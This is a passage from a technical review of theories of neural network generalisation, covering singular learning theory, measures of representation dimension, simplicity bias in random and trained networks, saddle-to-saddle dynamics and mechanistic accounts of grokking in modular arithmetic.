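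Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses the exponent instead. If the share of parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, then $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the eigenvalues above.) It is ½ for the loss $w^2$ and ¼ for $w^4$. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ serves as an effective number of parameters. Unlike curvature, $\lambda$ stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the function.

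The theory takes its name from singularities, the points where a set of solutions crosses itself or comes to a sharp point. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by $ab$ and the right output is always zero, giving the loss $(ab)^2$. Setting either weight to zero switches the unit off, so the solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. With both weights between $-1$ and 1, about 5.6% of settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss were $a^2$, only $a = 0$ would be a solution and the share would be 1%. The crossing leaves $\lambda$ at ½ but multiplies the volume of settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

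Volume matters if one averages over all parameter settings and weights each by how well it predicts the data. After $n$ examples, a setting with average loss $L$ has weight $e^{-nL}$. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing, and the share within $1/n$ of the minimum is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The sum is therefore about $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

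$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The solution with the lowest free energy dominates the average. Suppose one solution has $\lambda = 10$, and another has $\lambda = 50$ but a loss lower by 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the second solution's better fit lowers its free energy by 10, but its extra complexity raises it by 276, so the simpler solution dominates. With a million examples, the better fit lowers it by 10,000 and the extra complexity raises it by 553, so the more complex solution dominates. The switch comes at about 43,000 examples. The theory therefore predicts a preference for simpler solutions until there is enough data to favour a more complex one, and sudden changes between solutions as the data grow.

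The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* uses this formula to explain why large networks need not overfit. Training can reduce the effective number of parameters by switching units off or making weights cancel. The total number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so extra parameters increase the complexity penalty only if they raise $\lambda$. But the formula gives no reason to expect $\lambda$ to fall as a network grows.

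The biggest source of doubt, according to the essay, is the link to practice, because the argument concerns a Bayesian average and real training runs SGD from one starting point. The coefficient is also extremely hard to calculate for realistic networks. When the essay appeared, theorists were still working through single-layer networks, and the phase transitions the theory predicts had been observed in toy models.

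### The dimensions of activations

A network's activations have dimensions of their own. To count them, a researcher passes many inputs through the network, records the activations in one layer, and asks how many directions they spread over. One measure starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of a matrix of activations, or of similarities between them, and computes

$$\rho = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

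This is the effective rank, and $e^\rho$ turns it into a count. The participation ratio is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are now the variances of the activations along each direction. A third measure is the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. For the earlier values of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.001, the three counts are 1.36, 1.20 and 2. Absolute values are therefore not comparable between studies that use different measures, though trends may be.

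Huh et al. (2023), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, measured effective rank in networks of 1 to 16 layers. They drew 4,096 random parameter settings at each depth, before any training, and found that deeper networks mapped the same 256 inputs to representations of lower effective rank. The difference remained after they trained the networks to zero training error, and it appeared with several optimisers, including random search. Some of the difference arises because a deep network multiplies its layers together. If a layer acts on two directions and stretches one twice as much as the other, its effective rank, expressed as a number of dimensions, is 1.89. Eight identical layers in a row stretch that direction 256 times as much as the other, and the effective rank drops to 1.03.

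Low rank helps only when it suits the task. In one experiment by Huh and colleagues, networks with 4 and 8 layers generalised best, and those with 16 did worse. In another, deep networks couldn't fit high-rank linear functions that shallow networks fitted perfectly. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to the representations and don't extend it to the simplicity of the function. Their result is about depth, so it can't support a general claim about parameter counts.

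The count also depends on the layer. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the dimension of each class separately in two image networks and found that early layers raised it while later layers lowered it. Training strengthened this pattern by most of their measures, but in the network trained on CIFAR-10, the dimension measured over longer distances rose in every layer. A trained network can therefore raise the dimension of its inputs before lowering it, and measuring only the last layer misses the initial rise.

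The number of dimensions measured in a language model depends on whether the measure allows for curvature in the set of activations. In the video of the bouncing ball, each frame depends on one number, the ball's height, so the frames lie on a curve, which has a nonlinear dimension of 1. But if the ball is 10 pixels tall and the frame is 100 pixels tall, the ball has 91 possible positions. No frame is a weighted sum of the others, so the frames span 91 linear dimensions. At ten times the resolution they would span 901, even though the ball's motion would be the same.

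Lee, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found the same split in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text, at seven sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the linear dimension by counting the directions that hold 99% of the variance, and the nonlinear dimension by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a curve, but only about 7% farther in ten dimensions.

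Averaged over layers, the linear dimension grew in proportion to the width of the model's internal vectors, while the nonlinear dimension stayed flat. The inputs were 16-word sentences, and the measurements used only the activations at the last token, so the results might differ for longer texts. This is still the best-controlled comparison of language models of different sizes covered here.

Better networks sometimes use more dimensions. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the participation ratio in the last layer of 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers with 1.2 to 306 million parameters. After controlling for size, Yadav found that networks with a higher ratio were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10. Networks that reduced the dimension more between the first and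 last layers were also more accurate (a correlation of −0.71 on ImageNet after the same control). The better classifiers seem to reduce the dimension a lot and still keep many distinct features in the last layer, which makes sense if they must tell 1,000 classes apart.

Yadav also tested 15 language models on sorting news articles by topic. Performance had a correlation of 0.69 with the change in dimension between the first and last layers, and 0.07 with model size. With 15 models, the true correlation with size could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.56, so size could still matter. If he defined the change in dimension as he did for images, the positive correlation of 0.69 means that language models did better when they compressed less, the reverse of the pattern for images. He argues that the link is causal, because adding noise to activations lowers accuracy. But noise disrupts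 much more than the dimension, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

### Patterns shared by many networks

A collection of networks can also be low-dimensional. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations of architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation and starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, giving 151,407 models. They described each model by its predicted probabilities for all 50,000 training images, so each model is a point in a 450,000-dimensional space.

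Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between those points, and 50 captured 98%. On ImageNet, with 792 models, the figures were 84% and 96%. When Mao and colleagues trained networks on random labels and then switched to the true labels, the networks soon joined the common path. Larger networks followed a similar path to smaller ones of a similar architecture, but moved along it faster. So this experiment provides no evidence that network size changes the dimension of the path.

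Some of the agreement is unavoidable. Most networks start close to random guessing, and any two that fit all the training labels must end in nearly the same place, because the space records predictions on those same labels. It is more surprising that they share a route between the two ends, since that route is clearly different from the shortest one. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear networks, which are easier to analyse, to argue that the route has few dimensions because the task does. If that is right, the low dimension reflects the photographs and their labels more than any bias in the network.

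In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for shared structure in the weights of more than 1,200 models. They grouped the models by architecture, subtracted each group's average weights, and searched each layer for directions that account for most of the remaining variation. The models included about 500 vision transformers, 50 versions of the language model LLaMA3-8B, and 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small set of added weights that fine-tunes a model for one task. For the adapters, 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the information.

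The idea was tested on five vision transformers that had played no part in finding the shared directions. Projecting their weights onto 16 of these directions reduced average accuracy only from 91.3% to 87.8%. Describing a model this way still takes more than 16 numbers per layer. For a 768-by-768 weight matrix, each model needs 12,288 numbers of its own if one side of the matrix uses 16 shared directions, or 256 if both sides do.

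Kaushik and colleagues downloaded many of these models from public sources without filtering them, and fine-tuned models could resemble each other because they started from the same weights. There is less evidence from networks trained independently. For nine ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on different data, the shared directions gave an average accuracy of 77.9% on tasks that weren't used to find those directions, compared with 81.0% for the original networks. The method can't compare different architectures, so it can't show whether larger models share fewer directions. Kaushik and colleagues present their theory as motivation that depends on certain assumptions, not as a proof that such subspaces are universal.

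### Which claims about larger models hold

Three kinds of evidence suggest that larger models find lower-dimensional solutions. The most direct is that among image networks of the same design that fit their training data, wider ones have fewer directions of sharp curvature. However, curvature also depends on the scale of the weights, which weakens this evidence. Among pretrained language models, at least those of 2020, larger ones needed smaller adjustments during fine-tuning. Size is a plausible explanation, but it is unclear how much of the effect came from size and how much from better pretraining. Deeper networks also produced representations of lower rank.

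The claim fails as a general law. Intrinsic dimension barely changed across networks trained from scratch on MNIST, and the nonlinear dimension of Pythia's activations stayed flat while the linear dimension rose. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that several measures of dimension grow much more slowly than the parameter count, or not at all. This is enough to explain how a network with spare parameters might avoid using them, but it doesn't establish that the bias towards simplicity strengthens with size.

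A small number of dimensions does not guarantee a simple function. The rule "answer yes when $\sin(wx)$ is positive" has only one parameter, but for any number of suitably chosen inputs, it can reproduce any pattern of yes and no if $w$ is chosen to match that pattern. The digits of $w$ encode the memorised answers, so a measure of simplicity has to count the precision of each parameter as well as the number of parameters.

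## Where the preference for simple functions comes from

A randomly drawn $w$ in $\sin(wx)$ would almost never reproduce a long list of memorised answers. This suggests measuring a function's simplicity by how often it comes up in repeated random draws of all of a network's parameters. This measure takes into account how precisely the parameters must be set to produce the function.

One explanation of simplicity bias is architectural and builds on this measure. If random parameters give simple functions far more often than complex ones, almost any method of fitting the parameters to the data will produce a simple function. The other explanation is based on the path of training. If gradient descent starts from a very simple function and adds complexity in stages, it may fit the data before it reaches a complex function.

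The explanations lead to different predictions. If the architecture is responsible, enough random guesses at the parameters should find functions as good as those gradient descent finds, and a network whose random parameters tend to give complex functions should generalise badly. If the path of training is responsible, the learning rate, the optimiser and the starting weights should affect how well a network generalises, even when the architecture stays the same.

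### What random parameters compute

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in 2018 that the preference comes from the network's architecture, using Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Mingard, Rees and colleagues extended the argument in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Seven inputs have 128 possible settings, so listing a function's outputs in a fixed order gives a string of 128 bits, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Both groups scored complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is related to the method behind zip files and gives low scores to strings that repeat earlier patterns.

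Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters of a ten-layer network 100 million times. If every function were equally likely, they could expect never to see the same one twice. Instead, a few simple functions came up again and again. The probability that random parameters give a function $f$ is called the prior over functions, and it obeys roughly

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity score and $a$ and $b$ are constants. In his thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), Mingard describes the same pattern by rank. The second most common function is about half as probable as the most common, the third about a third as probable, and so on. If that held exactly for all $2^{128}$ functions, the most common one would appear about once in 89 draws.

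The formula only sets an upper limit on a function's probability, so it rules out common complex functions but allows rare simple ones. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) concludes more generally that a simpler hypothesis is often, but not always, more probable than a complex one.

A preference for simple functions also has to be strong enough to outweigh the greater number of complex ones. Roughly $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. If each has probability $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and a random network is as likely to have one complexity as another. If the preference is slightly weaker, with each function's probability proportional to $2^{-0.9K}$, the total probability of complexity $K$ is proportional to $2^{0.1K}$. A complexity of 100 is then about 500 times as likely as a complexity of 10. Each simple function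 is still far more probable than each complex one, but a random network will usually compute a complex function.

### From random networks to trained ones

Earlier studies could not change this preference much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalised. Mingard and colleagues changed it by using the tanh activation function, which flattens out for large inputs, and varying $\sigma_w$, the spread of the random weights. When $\sigma_w$ is large, such a network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. At $\sigma_w = 1$ the prior was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. At $\sigma_w = 8$ the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the greater number of complex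 functions.

They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 input settings and tested them on the rest. There are $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training half exactly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. For simple targets, the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ generalised much better than the chaotic network with $\sigma_w = 8$. The first usually found a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually found a more complex one. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

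In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a complexity limit. For the learner without a preference, error grew steadily as they raised the limit. For the network with $\sigma_w = 1$, raising it beyond the target's complexity made little difference, because the network rarely learned the more complex functions.

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a prediction about training. Once the training examples are fixed, a function either fits them all or is ruled out, so the prior alone decides among the survivors. Averaged over many possible training sets of $m$ examples, the probability of ending at $f$ is approximately

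$$P(f \mid \text{data}) \propto P(f)\,\bigl(1 - \epsilon(f)\bigr)^m$$

where $\epsilon(f)$ is the share of all inputs that $f$ gets wrong. The second factor is the likelihood, the chance that $f$ survives $m$ random examples. Suppose a simple function is wrong on 10% of inputs, and its prior probability is 1,024 times that of the true function. Each example multiplies its advantage by 0.9, so the true function overtakes it at about 66 examples, the same kind of switch that the free energy formula predicts.

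Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity. For each group, they multiplied the measured prior by a likelihood estimated from the group's five most accurate functions. They compared the result with 1,000 networks trained by a variant of SGD, stopping each as soon as it fitted its training data. The prediction matched the main trends for both values of $\sigma_w$, for several targets and for different amounts of data. This is impressive because the calculation doesn't use gradients, a learning rate or a training path. But it predicts how complex the learned functions will be, which is easier than predicting the functions themselves.

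Larger $\sigma_w$ also increased test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for tanh networks trained on 1,000 and 5,000 images. Mingard and colleagues could not compute the likelihood for images, so they argue from the resemblance to the Boolean results. Changing $\sigma_w$ is also an ambiguous test of the architectural explanation, because it alters both the prior and where gradient descent starts. Someone who attributes the preference for simple functions to the path of training would expect the starting point to matter too.

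### What depth adds

Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, calculated a prior exactly for a simpler system. Each node in his network computes a Boolean function of every node in the layer below, and that function is drawn at random from all the possible ones.

There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, so a single random node computes each with probability 6.25%. Adding two random nodes between the inputs and the top node makes these probabilities unequal. For each of the four settings of $a$ and $b$, the two middle nodes produce a random pair of bits, which the top node maps to an output. If $w$ of the top node's four possible input pairs map to 1, the network outputs 1 for each setting with probability $w/4$. When $w = 3$, for example, the network outputs 1 for all four settings with probability $(3/4)^4$, or 32%. Averaging over all 16 top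 nodes gives 17% for "always 1" and the same for "always 0". Each function with a single 1 or a single 0 gets 5.3%, and each function with two of each gets 4.1%.

Every added layer repeats this resampling. Once all the answers agree, later resampling cannot bring back the missing value, so the constant functions become more probable at the expense of the rest. With four layers, each of the two constants has a probability of 31%. In *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026), Fink shows that the bias among the other functions develops before the constants take over. The bias is therefore strongest at a critical depth, which is proportional to the number of input settings. Far beyond that depth, the network computes either "always 0" or "always 1", with equal probability.

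This result is exact, but it applies to untrained nodes without weights. With real activation functions, adding layers can either strengthen simplicity bias or remove it. Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) found in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* that nodes biased towards one answer, such as ReLU units or AND gates, narrow the range of functions in deep random networks. With balanced nodes, such as ones that output only the sign of their input, and suitable starting conditions, the distribution over functions becomes uniform as depth goes to infinity.

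### Learning one unit at a time

The best-developed account of the training path is saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Training slows near a saddle and speeds up after leaving it, so the loss curve looks like a staircase. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) argue that each plateau corresponds to a function that a smaller network could express. They measure a function's complexity by the number of units needed to express it, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

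Their argument starts from the fact that a wide network can compute any function a narrower one can. A narrow network at a point where its gradient is zero can be widened by adding a unit whose weights are all zero, or by splitting one unit into two copies that share its output between them. The function stays the same and, for the common kinds of unit, the gradient stays zero. The best solution of every smaller network is therefore also a point of zero gradient in the larger one, usually a saddle.

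The larger network can also keep behaving like a smaller one during training. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and act as a single unit. Zhang, Saxe and Latham call a set of weights that training cannot leave an invariant manifold. Random starting weights don't lie exactly on such a manifold, but if they are small, training can bring them close to it because some weights grow much faster than others.

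The timing is easy to follow in a network without activation functions. Suppose it learns two outputs, $y_1 = 2x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$, from independent inputs with a variance of 1, and all its weights start near 0.001. At first its outputs are close to zero, so its summed squared error averages about $4 + 1 = 5$. The weights that produce $y_1$ grow roughly like $e^{2t}$ and those that produce $y_2$ like $e^t$, because the growth rate depends on the covariance between input and output.

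The faster weights reach a size of 1 at about $t = 3.5$, when the slower ones are still near 0.03. By then the network has learned $y_1$ but still predicts almost zero for $y_2$. That is the best a network with a single hidden unit could do, and it leaves an error of 1. The loss stays near 1 until the slower weights catch up at about $t = 7$, and then falls to zero.

A different mechanism produces the same staircase in attention layers. In a simplified version of attention, a unit grows at a rate that depends on the square of its size, as in $\dot v = v^2$. If one unit starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the larger reaches 1 at $t = 49$, when the smaller has reached only about 0.02. Small differences in the starting weights therefore determine which head learns first.

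These mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations. Making all the correlations equally strong removed every plateau from the linear network except the initial one, but only shortened those in simplified attention. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in simplified attention, while widening the linear network had little effect.

The account's analysis of timing covers only two-layer networks in idealised cases, and the extension to deep networks rests on simulations and a conjecture. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't show the staircase, because those weights lie far from the invariant manifolds. Two-layer tanh networks probably don't show it either, because their units can align without acting as a single unit.

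Learning in stages also doesn't guarantee a simple result, since a network can keep adding units until it has memorised random labels. But Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that training can stop before an overparameterised network fits its training data exactly. In their setting, the data follow a linear rule plus noise, and the network starts with small weights. Given at least on the order of $d^3 \log d$ examples, for inputs with $d$ features, the network converges to a nearly linear function and leaves the noise unfitted, however many units it has. The proof needs restrictive assumptions about the inputs.

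### Guessing, and forgetting the starting point

Removing gradient descent is one way to separate the explanations. Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, searched for networks by random guessing and concluded that generalisation doesn't require the implicit bias of gradient descent. This supports the architectural explanation, as does Huh and colleagues' finding that deep networks had low-rank representations even under random search.

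However, guessing is practical only for small problems. Without any bias, the chance of matching 20 yes-or-no labels is about one in a million, and each further label halves it. A favourable prior improves the odds for simple labels, but nobody could find a network that fits 50,000 photographs by guessing.

For larger problems, researchers can compare trained networks with estimates of what random sampling would give. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two roughly agreed for many data sets and architectures. Mingard's thesis limits the agreement to wide networks and examines its failure when networks learn new features of the data during training.

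In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of its starting weights. If training erases the effect of the starting weights, their scale should not affect test accuracy.

| Training method, batches of 128 images | Gap in test accuracy between best and worst scale |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 points |
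| Adam, same learning rate | 4.3 points |
| Muon, same learning rate | 4.0 points |
| Standard recipe for SGD | 0.0 points |

Adam and Muon are optimisers that reshape each step instead of following the raw gradient. The standard recipe, which combines a high learning rate with momentum, a penalty on large weights and randomly altered copies of the images, gave the best accuracy, 94.2%. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training data. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes over the data barely changed the gap.

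A model with two weights shows how the starting weights can affect where training ends. Suppose the model computes $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights, and must fit the point $x = 1$, $y = 1$. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so weights that start at $(3, 0)$ end near $(3.02, 0.33)$, while weights that start at $(0.1, 0)$ end near $(1, 1)$. A penalty on large weights shrinks this difference exponentially, at a rate set by the strength of the penalty. For the image network, Das and colleagues multiplied the penalty strength by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The gap in accuracy was still 17.4 points when this product was about 0.94, but was below 1 point when it was about 4.7.

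Das and colleagues conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training rather than from the prior over functions. But their experiment doesn't quite test that prior. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, so multiplying a layer's starting weights by ten leaves the untrained network's predicted classes almost unchanged. The prior over functions should therefore be nearly the same at every scale. The scale does change how far a training step of a given size moves the weights relative to their magnitude.

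On this reading, the result is stronger evidence for the role of training than it would be if the prior had also changed. The networks had the same architecture and nearly the same prior, and all fitted the data, but their accuracy differed by about 26 points. The Bayesian calculation that worked for seven binary inputs would not have predicted this difference, because it leaves out the learning rate.

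But even the worst network, at 58.6%, did far better than the 10% expected from guessing. Poor training made the networks generalise less well, but it didn't turn them into lookup tables. This fits a distinction Mingard and colleagues draw between why large networks generalise at all and why some generalise better than others. They attribute the first to the prior together with structure in the data. They expect the optimiser to matter for the second, and suggest that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases the optimiser adds. In a simplified network with discrete weights, Mingard also found that a penalty on large weights strengthened the prior's existing preference for simple functions.

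### Simple relative to what

Each of these results uses a different definition of simplicity. Fink measures a Boolean function's complexity by the number of bits needed to state how many inputs it maps to 1 and then to identify it among all functions with that count. Mingard's simplified network is biased towards functions with a short disjunctive normal form, which is a list of conditions joined by "or", each made of input values joined by "and". The table applies both measures to functions of seven inputs.

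| Function | Fink's measure | Shortest list of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | 7 bits | one condition, always true |
| Answer 1 only if all inputs are 1 | 14 bits | one condition on seven inputs |
| Copy the first input | 131 bits | one condition on one input |
| Answer 1 if the number of 1s is odd | 131 bits | 64 conditions on seven inputs each |

Copying an input is among the simplest functions by one measure and as complex as possible by the other. Parity, the odd-or-even function, is complex by both, even though a programmer could write it in one line. It isn't simple for networks, and Mingard's thesis discusses it as a special case on which they generalise badly. Fink's theorem therefore establishes a preference for lopsided lists of answers, which is narrower than a preference for short programs.

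Kolmogorov complexity doesn't settle the matter, because its value can vary by a constant between programming languages, and for a 128-bit string that constant could be larger than any difference of interest. Mingard and colleagues report that several other measures give results similar to theirs, which is reassuring for typical functions but doesn't cover cases like parity. *Simple versus Short*, an essay on singular learning theory, warns against assuming that description length is fundamentally connected to the simplicity bias the theory describes through the learning coefficient.

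Architecture also determines which inputs count as similar. Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every photograph in the same way. A fully connected network, whose starting weights treat all pixels alike, learns the shuffled task exactly as easily as the original. The shuffled task is harder for a convolutional network, which detects patterns among neighbouring pixels. The shuffled photographs contain the same information, but the rule that separates cats from dogs is now more complex relative to that network.

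*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for large networks based on their outputs instead of their parameters. The method fits a polynomial to a network's output along a straight line between two data points, then averages the degrees of the polynomial's terms, weighted by the size of their coefficients. Among ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings, this effective degree correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. The measure is useful for comparing networks, but it too depends on an encoding, because a straight line between two photographs depends on how their pixels are represented.

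A preference for simple functions helps only if the right answers are simple in the same sense. If all $2^{128}$ functions of seven inputs were equally likely to be the target, the 64 unseen answers would be random, and no learner could beat chance on average. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data instead tend to have low complexity, as do the functions that networks favour. This explains how one kind of network can succeed on many unrelated problems. It also means that simplicity bias can fail, depending on the kind of data people collect.

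Teney and colleagues find that the bias depends on design choices such as the activation function and does not always help. Similarly, the more strongly biased network in the Boolean experiments lost most of its advantage when the target was complex. According to Mingard's thesis, a prior that favours simple functions too strongly underfits many targets.

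## Networks that generalise long after memorising their training data

Many networks start doing well on new examples while still fitting their training data, so it is hard to observe a switch from a memorised solution to a general one. On some small tasks, however, networks fit the training data long before they do well on new examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named this delay in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

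Their best-known run used division modulo 97, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. It had about 400,000 parameters, or 86 for each training equation, not counting those that encode the symbols. Its accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there became nearly perfect only after close to a million.

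The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When the network was trained on around 25% to 30% of a table of permutations of five objects, each percentage point removed from that share raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make generalisation take five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. For one of the more complicated operations, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the network did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

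### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes after it generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turned each number into an angle on a circle and added the angles.

A 12-hour clock shows the method. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

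$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 270° and 150° these give 0.5 and 0.866, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, helps to separate them:

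| Answer to 9 + 5 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. Adding 1 to a number rotates it by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn, depending on the circle. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

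Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also deleted the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) that the last layer uses to compute the outputs. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing, at 4.73.

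They used the same method to track how the algorithm developed during training. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the outputs, and the training loss with those frequencies removed, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes over the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the circle algorithm, while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The test loss dropped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost what it had memorised. The jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual change that the usual measurements don't show.

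Networks can find related algorithms for other tasks. Multiplication modulo a prime had seemed to involve nearly every frequency, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had analysed it in the wrong coordinates. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, their product is $3^5$, or 5. The network places numbers on the circle according to their exponents, so it can multiply by adding exponents. This matters for the premise about human concepts, because a network's variables can be familiar and still look like noise until someone finds the right way to read them.

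*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric features in an image-generating network trained on numbers shown as pictures. But networks don't always learn the circle algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums.

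### Why training replaces a solution that already fits

A network that already gets every training example right can lower its loss further by increasing its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, but this usually requires larger weights. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, limits their growth. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that this conflict drives the switch from memorising to generalising. They use "circuit" for a mechanism inside a network that maps inputs to outputs, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights.

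"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" proposes that grokking needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. The memorising circuit develops first and fits the training data. Training can then lower the total of loss and weight penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, the general circuit never grew if it was less efficient, and the delay before generalisation disappeared if both were learned at the same speed.

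The general circuit should be more efficient only when there is enough data. It needs no changes to handle another example, but a memorising circuit has to store each one. Suppose that logits of a certain size require a squared weight norm of 200 from the general circuit, and 0.1 per training example from the memorising circuit. Memorising is then cheaper below 2,000 examples and more expensive above. Varma and colleagues call the crossover the critical data set size, and they derived four predictions from it, which they tested mainly on addition modulo 113:

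1. *Memorising should become less efficient as data grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same.* They trained some networks on random labels, so that these could only memorise, and others on enough data to make them almost purely general. The weight norm needed for a given logit rose with the amount of data in the first group and stayed flat in the second. Efficiency also varied widely with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than general ones.
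2. *A network that has generalised should lose the ability if its data set shrinks below the critical size.* They trained networks on the full table and then continued on a small part of it. Test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero as the remaining part got smaller, with a sharp transition. They call this ungrokking.
3. *The strength of weight decay should not move that transition.* It didn't. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
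4. *Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy.* At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did. Their theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it.

Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results because one would not expect a network to change when examples it already answers correctly are removed from its training data. It also shows that the general solution has no built-in advantage, since with few enough examples a lookup table is more efficient and training returns to it. The free energy formula and the Bayesian calculation implied a similar dependence on the amount of data.

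The explanation does not account for why general circuits develop more slowly. More seriously, it relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their best-known run. Varma and colleagues concede that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent has an implicit bias with a similar effect.

### Complexity during training

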